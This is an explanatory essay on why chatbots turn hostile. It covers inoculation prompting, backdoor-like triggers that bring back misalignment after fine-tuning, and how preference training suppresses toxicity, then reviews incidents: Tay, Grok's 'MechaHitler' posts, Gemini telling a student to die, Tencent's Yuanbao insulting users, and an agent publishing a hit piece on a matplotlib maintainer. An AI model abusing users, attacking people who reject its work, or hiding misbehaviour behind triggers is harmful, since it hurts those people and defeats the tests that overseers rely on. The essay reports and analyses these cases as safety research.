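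Tan and colleagues tested transfer to a more distant task by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, then giving it general chat requests. The model answered these in Spanish and in capitals too. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", it answered chat requests in English but still often used capitals, though somewhat less than before. In a smaller Qwen model, the prompt did not reduce the capitals. Inoculation can therefore stop a way of writing from spreading to unrelated requests, at least when the trait is as easy to name as a language.

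Another explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns to any fixed prompt and drops it when the prompt is removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to this. It can't explain the whole effect, because Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt gave no protection when it closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaw in the training data. They also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

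### When much of the forum is polite

Real forum data contains many civil replies, which don't match a prompt asking for a mean answer. Wichers and colleagues tested the extreme case by training only on non-toxic Change My View replies with the mean prompts still attached. The model's replies stayed about as persuasive and became no more toxic, but it became worse at following instructions on a general test. Every training example paired a request for rudeness with a polite answer, so training rewarded ignoring the prompt. The same procedure on clean coding data did not harm instruction following. One of the researchers pointed out in the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post announcing both papers, that the model still had to follow the rest of the prompt to solve the coding problem.

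Studies conflict on whether a general instruction works when only some of the training data is bad. Tan and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of secure and insecure programs, with a trigger phrase marking the insecure ones. Describing the assistant in the prompt as malicious did much less to prevent harm than describing it as malicious only when an unusual token appeared. Wichers and colleagues, by contrast, added the same request for cheating to both honest and dishonest code, and all their prompts helped. A cautious developer would label the hostile posts and add the instruction only to those, but labelling them requires a classifier that can recognise contempt, which is prone to all the errors described earlier.

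In preliminary tests on the Reddit and coding data, inoculation also worked less well with more training steps. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. If so, the method may suit a short fine-tuning run better than continued pretraining on a whole forum.

### A weaker result in newer models

Africa and Holmes returned to Change My View with three much larger models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They used 5,000 training examples and a variant called stratified inoculation, which attaches the mean prompt to hostile replies and mixes in civil replies under other prompts. They did not run plain inoculation on this task.

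A judge model, instructed to judge tone and not argument, scored how mean or harassing the replies were. The scores below are out of 100. "Not asked" is the average across several kinds of prompt with no request for hostility, and "asked" covers prompts with a request for a mean reply or something close to it.

| Version of the model | Qwen, not asked | Gemma, not asked | OLMo, not asked | Qwen, asked | Gemma, asked | OLMo, asked |
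|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the replies | not given | not given | not given | 59 | 13 | 65 |
| Trained without inoculation | 24.7 | 22.8 | 8.8 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 81.8 |
| Trained with stratified inoculation | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| Hostile learning kept in separate weights, then deleted | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When nobody asked for hostility, stratified inoculation lowered it modestly in Qwen and Gemma but more than doubled it in OLMo. Some of the reduction may be due to the civil replies rather than the prompt. Persuasiveness collapsed in every version, including the one without inoculation, so the experiment can't confirm the earlier finding that a model can stay persuasive without being abusive. Many replies were also incoherent, and harassment scores for such replies don't mean much.

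The last row shows a method called GRAFT, which sends whatever the model learns from flagged hostile replies into a separate set of weights. The developer deletes these weights before release. The scores are low, but Gemma wrote nonsense after the deletion, and some of the Qwen runs were also mostly incoherent. The method also did more than return the models to their original state, since Qwen scored 59 on request before any of this training and 4.4 after it. The civil replies updated the weights that remained, so the result may mostly show that training on polite replies makes a model polite.

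Africa and Holmes's own method replaces the English instruction with an invented word that no user can type. They teach the model the word from pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The method worked well for reckless sports advice but failed for harassment, apparently because the model never learned the word properly. The hostile examples were real Reddit replies, and the civil ones were rewrites by another language model, so the two sets differed in much more than hostility. When asked to name what was distinctive about a reply, the models scored only 0.44 on average. Africa and Holmes suspect that the models never learned to separate toxicity from the other differences in register, the same problem that led a style code to learn the grammar of headlines.

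### Behaviour that comes back on cue

After training on the classroom version of the insecure code, GPT-4.1 misbehaved mainly on classroom-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that several common remedies hide harmful behaviour in the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

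Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost entirely normal on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as a Python string, which is how code stores text. Further training on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations did not reliably fix a model first trained on insecure code. The model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code.

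Inoculation also leaves triggers that can bring misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training instruction could do this, as could innocent prompts of similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that restored the behaviour most strongly also produced activations closest to the inoculation prompt's. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used an invented quarantine marker in their training prompts. Telling the finished model that it was "in quarantine mode" raised misalignment even without the marker, although the same cue had no effect before the harmful training.

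These results concern misalignment rather than rude wording. For tone, the obvious danger is that a model seems courteous until someone pastes in a forum thread or asks it to "write a response to this post". The few direct measurements show a milder effect than one might expect. When Wichers and colleagues asked their Change My View models for a mean reply, the inoculated model was less hostile than the one trained without inoculation. In Africa and Holmes's experiment, asking for meanness raised the inoculated models' scores by only 5 to 7 points. Innocent prompts that resemble the training instruction are a harder test than requests for rudeness, which are an easy trigger to think of. Africa and Holmes's "not asked" scores include several such prompts, among them a negation of the instruction and a harmless request in the same form. The inoculated models averaged between 18 and 21 across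 all the "not asked" prompts, though an average could hide a strong reaction to one kind of prompt.

If hostility returned only on forum-like prompts, it would mean that the model had tied the register to a situation, as people do. The practical question would then be how many ordinary requests resemble that situation closely enough to trigger the hostility. The models in the Brain Rot experiment recovered only partly after much more instruction tuning, which shows that the damage from raw posts is not always confined in this way.

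### Preference training that goes around the problem

Most chatbots are polite partly because of preference training, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects a model's ability to produce abusive text. They used GPT-2 medium, already old at the time, because it was small enough to examine closely.

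Each layer of such a model contains thousands of small units. Each unit responds to a particular pattern in the current activations. The better the match, the more strongly the unit adds a fixed vector that makes some words more likely and others less. The team trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for units whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe's. One promoted swear words, another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". GPT-2 therefore seems to have had partly separate mechanisms for obscenity and contempt, which a single toxicity score would not distinguish.

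They then trained the model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely, while keeping the model close to its original version. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The training left the toxic units almost unchanged. It made many tiny adjustments in earlier layers, which shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the patterns these units respond to. To check this, the team made seven of the toxic units ten times as sensitive. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

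Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that quieting the most toxic units accounts for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity from preference training. They repeated the earlier analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, setting the 256 most toxic units in each original model to their activity levels after preference training. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

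The rest came from small shifts across all the units. After training, slightly more than half of them pushed the activations away from toxicity and the others pushed towards it, and the net effect was a reduction. Yang and colleagues found that changing four broad groups of units together cut toxicity by more than the training itself in GPT-2 and Mistral, and by nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. The weights had again barely changed, which is still consistent with the idea that training leaves the old capacity largely intact. But the idea that the capacity lies in a few abusive units that could be turned up fits the newer models much less well.

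Both studies measured continuations of provocative text, so neither shows how a polite model comes to insult someone who asks about tax. But they make it less surprising that, as Hawkins and colleagues found, a little further training can bring back hostility even when the new data contains none. If a model's politeness depends on many small adjustments, further training could easily disturb it by accident.

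### Leaving the hostile text out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the tone by filtering its training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) lists the filters used for several earlier models. Google filtered T5's data with simple rules for quality, toxicity and length. For Chinchilla, DeepMind combined quality rules with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit material. BLOOM's developers removed low-quality text and pornography from the data for their open multilingual model. These filters mostly target obscenity and junk, so contemptuous but well-written text would probably get through.

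Continued pretraining on civil pages made GPT-2 less toxic by default, which favours removing hostile text from the training data. Pretraining on some 4chan posts made a model easier to steer away from toxicity later, which favours keeping a little hostile text. The two findings are compatible. A developer who plans no further training would want the lower default toxicity, while one who will train the model extensively might prefer that it represent hostility clearly.

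A compromise is to keep hostile text but label it. Africa and Holmes cite earlier work that tagged pretraining documents as good or bad, which resembles the source codes in CTRL. The quarantine marker was a version of this idea, but it failed under similar-sounding cues, which suggests that cues resembling a label can also trigger the hostile tone.

Filtering pretraining data also doesn't remove the forum posts that a company adds later, during fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared two models whose pretraining was meant to encourage aligned behaviour with one pretrained on unfiltered text. After harmful fine-tuning, all three had similar rates of misalignment, between 6.6% and 7.3%, and a strong inoculation prompt cut the rate to 0.2–0.3% in each. If tone works the same way, which nobody has shown, the prompts attached to forum posts during fine-tuning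 would matter more than what the developer removed from the pretraining data.

Cima and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution for helping a model understand a particular forum, which is to put the context in the prompt instead of training on the posts. Prompting with context produced no toxic replies in their experiment.

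## Deployed chatbots that turned hostile

Several public chatbots have insulted their users or other people while helping with tasks like homework, code and greeting cards, which most of the experiments left out. The hostility could have come from the internet text that the models learned from, which commentators sometimes blame, but it could also have come from the company's instructions or from the conversation, including any posts and web pages the chatbot had just read.

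### Tay and its Twitter audience

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours it was denying the Holocaust (BBC, *Tay*), and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who it said had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not identify.

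Tay's design makes its conversations with users a likely source of its hostility. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. It is unclear from Microsoft's apology whether the abuse changed how Tay spoke to everyone or whether Tay only repeated it to the users who had sent it. In the first case, Tay did learn a hostile register from social media, but it used that register on the same site and with much the same audience.

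Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and called it a great success. The contrast suggests that Tay's audience mattered, although the two chatbots also differed in language and probably in many other ways. Tay came out three years before GPT-2, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

### Grok and the instruction to match a post's tone

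Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler", made insinuations about a Jewish surname and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Some of the posts were jeering, but the worst would be just as antisemitic in formal prose.

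xAI blamed its instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update late on July 7 had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Willison (2025) reproduces the part of the statement that names three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. On that account Grok was copying the tone of its prompt, as described at the start, except that here an instruction required the copying.

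xAI says it found the three lines through "ablations", which normally means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. No other company reported a similar comparison for the incidents covered here. Because the test varies the instructions and keeps the model fixed, it can show that Grok would not have written the posts without those lines, but not that the model's training was irrelevant. Another model given the same lines might have matched an angry thread without praising Hitler. In NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which doesn't follow from the ablations.

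Musk's own remarks don't settle the matter. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget reports. In a July 13 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he complained of a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense on the internet and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense. If he meant the text Grok had learned from, he was blaming the training data as well. Days before the incident, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It withdrew this instruction on July 8 but did not include it among the three it later blamed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that training, instructions and the material Grok collects had all probably played a part, which seems about as much as the public evidence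 supports.

Soon afterwards, the next version, Grok 4, had a separate problem. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison quotes. A chatbot can therefore pick up offensive text while answering, even if that text was in neither its training data nor its instructions.

In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated prompts, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Grok was repeating a claim rather than a tone, but an instruction could spread a tone in the same way. So hostility in an unrelated task is not necessarily the result of training.

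### Gemini and the homework questions

The best-known case of a chatbot insulting a user during an unrelated task occurred in November 2024, when a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about older adults. The student shared the conversation, and PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that Gemini gave ordinary answers to about 20 questions. According to Vice, the last prompt was a true-or-false question about how many American grandparents head households with children. Gemini replied with a message addressed to "you, human" that called the student "a waste of time and resources" and "a stain on the universe", and told him to die.

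In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was one. But the message was fluent and had a single theme, so "non-sensical" describes it poorly and doesn't explain why it appeared where it did. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that Google also called it "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". The student denied provoking the reply. Some Reddit users suspected hidden manipulation of the prompt, and Google did not answer CBS's questions about whether that was possible.

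If the transcript is complete, the prompt was neutral and the task was very different from a forum argument. But the reply doesn't meet the earlier definition of leakage, because Gemini never answered the question.

The wording doesn't clearly come from a forum, either. Hostile machines in science fiction often address people as "human", which people arguing online rarely do. The message also calls the student "a burden on society", a phrase common in arguments about ageing populations, so some of the language may have come from the homework. These are guesses based on style, which Google could check by searching the training data for similar passages.

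### Insults during coding help

In January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, to fix an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and recommended a plugin instead, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). In EyeShenzhen's translation (2026), it also complained that the user wasted other people's time every day. The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026) reports that this happened twice within two hours and that the user posted screenshots and a screen recording.

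Tencent apologised and described the replies as "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Citing its logs, it said that the user had done nothing to trigger them and that no employee had written them. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions screenshots from several users, so there may have been more than one case.

A month later, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting image and requested several changes. The finished image contained an obscene insult about his mother in place of the greeting. Tencent attributed this to abnormal outputs in conversations with many turns, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

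Yuanbao's remarks about the code resemble a learned forum register much more than Gemini's message does. An impatient member of a programming forum might well write "Can't you debug it yourself?" to a beginner. The task is also fairly close to what happens on such a forum, where people ask for help with broken code. The greeting card is a more distant task, but an obscenity about someone's mother could have been learned from almost any source. It is also unclear whose training data to examine, because Yuanbao lets users choose between Tencent's own model and one from DeepSeek, and the news reports don't identify which model wrote the insults.

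Gemini's message and both of Yuanbao's outbursts came after a series of requests. A human helper might lose patience at that point, and a model that had learned from such exchanges could respond to repeated requests with irritation. A simpler explanation is that longer conversations contain more replies, so they have more chances to include a strange one. A company could test between these explanations by checking whether the share of replies that are hostile rises as conversations get longer.

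Some users have noticed a chatbot's wording change without becoming contemptuous. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reports that many users complained in the summer of 2026 that ChatGPT had started to swear in ordinary conversations. The complaints coincided with a new model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna. The article suggests that new rules of conduct and the model's tendency to adapt to each user could be responsible, but OpenAI had not confirmed a cause.

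### A coding agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the post also accused him of hypocrisy, and the agent later apologised.

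The agent's personality instructions are public, if the anonymous person who ran it is telling the truth. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, from Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reprints the file. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, call things out, swear when it suits the moment and never let people intimidate it, but also not to "be an asshole". These instructions call for bluntness but not for attacks on anyone. A model following them could write a very rude code review without having learned any new hostility from forum posts.

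The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication, though the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. In support of the first possibility, The Shamblog reports that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. That pattern suggests a machine, but it would look the same if the operator had instructed the agent at the start.

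Nobody can trace the tone to one model's training, because the operator switched between models from several companies. The agent could also edit its own personality file, and the operator doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared in it. Early on, the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It may have read combative posts there, written a more combative description of itself and followed that description in later sessions. If so, the posts changed the agent's tone without changing the model, which none of the training experiments tested.

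The setting was also conducive to hostility. Someone had just rejected the agent's work, and disputes like that provoke contempt on forums. In the experiment by Cima and colleagues, the models trained on political Reddit replies were likewise answering hostile comments when they produced toxic text.

### Why an incident cannot establish a cause

To show that forum text made Gemini insult a student, someone would have to put the same 20 questions to a version of Gemini trained on civil text instead. No such version is public, and Google has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't search it for the source of the message. Google also blocked further sharing and continuation of the conversation, which protected other users but prevented outsiders from seeing what Gemini would write next. Google could replay the saved questions many thousands of times, which would at least show whether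 the insult was a one-off or a likely response to that conversation.

The number of ordinary conversations is also missing. Google described its case as "isolated" and Tencent described its own as "low-probability", but neither description is a rate. The Star reports that tens of millions of people use Yuanbao each day. Suppose 20 million people receive five replies each per day, or 100 million in total, and one reply in 10 million is abusive. About ten people a day would then receive abuse, and most might never post a screenshot. A few public complaints are compatible with that rate or with one many times higher or lower.

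Hostility this rare would escape almost any laboratory test. If the chance of an abusive reply is *p*, the number of replies *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

If a chatbot gives a hostile reply once in 10 million, a test would need about 30 million replies to be likely to catch one. Most of the earlier experiments scored a few thousand answers or fewer, so a model could pass all of them and still insult several users a day.

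News coverage also overrepresents extreme hostility, because a chatbot that tells a student to die makes international news, while one that answers tax questions with mild condescension doesn't, even if it does so to thousands of people.

The existing large-scale figures measure how often users are rude to chatbots. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), the finding comes from 8 million messages that people exchanged with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026 and then volunteered. Volunteers may not be typical users. Still, if insults are this common, some hostile replies will be responses to hostile messages, and a useful count of hostile replies would have to separate those from replies to neutral messages.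 Researchers could make that count from a collection like this one if it includes the chatbots' replies.
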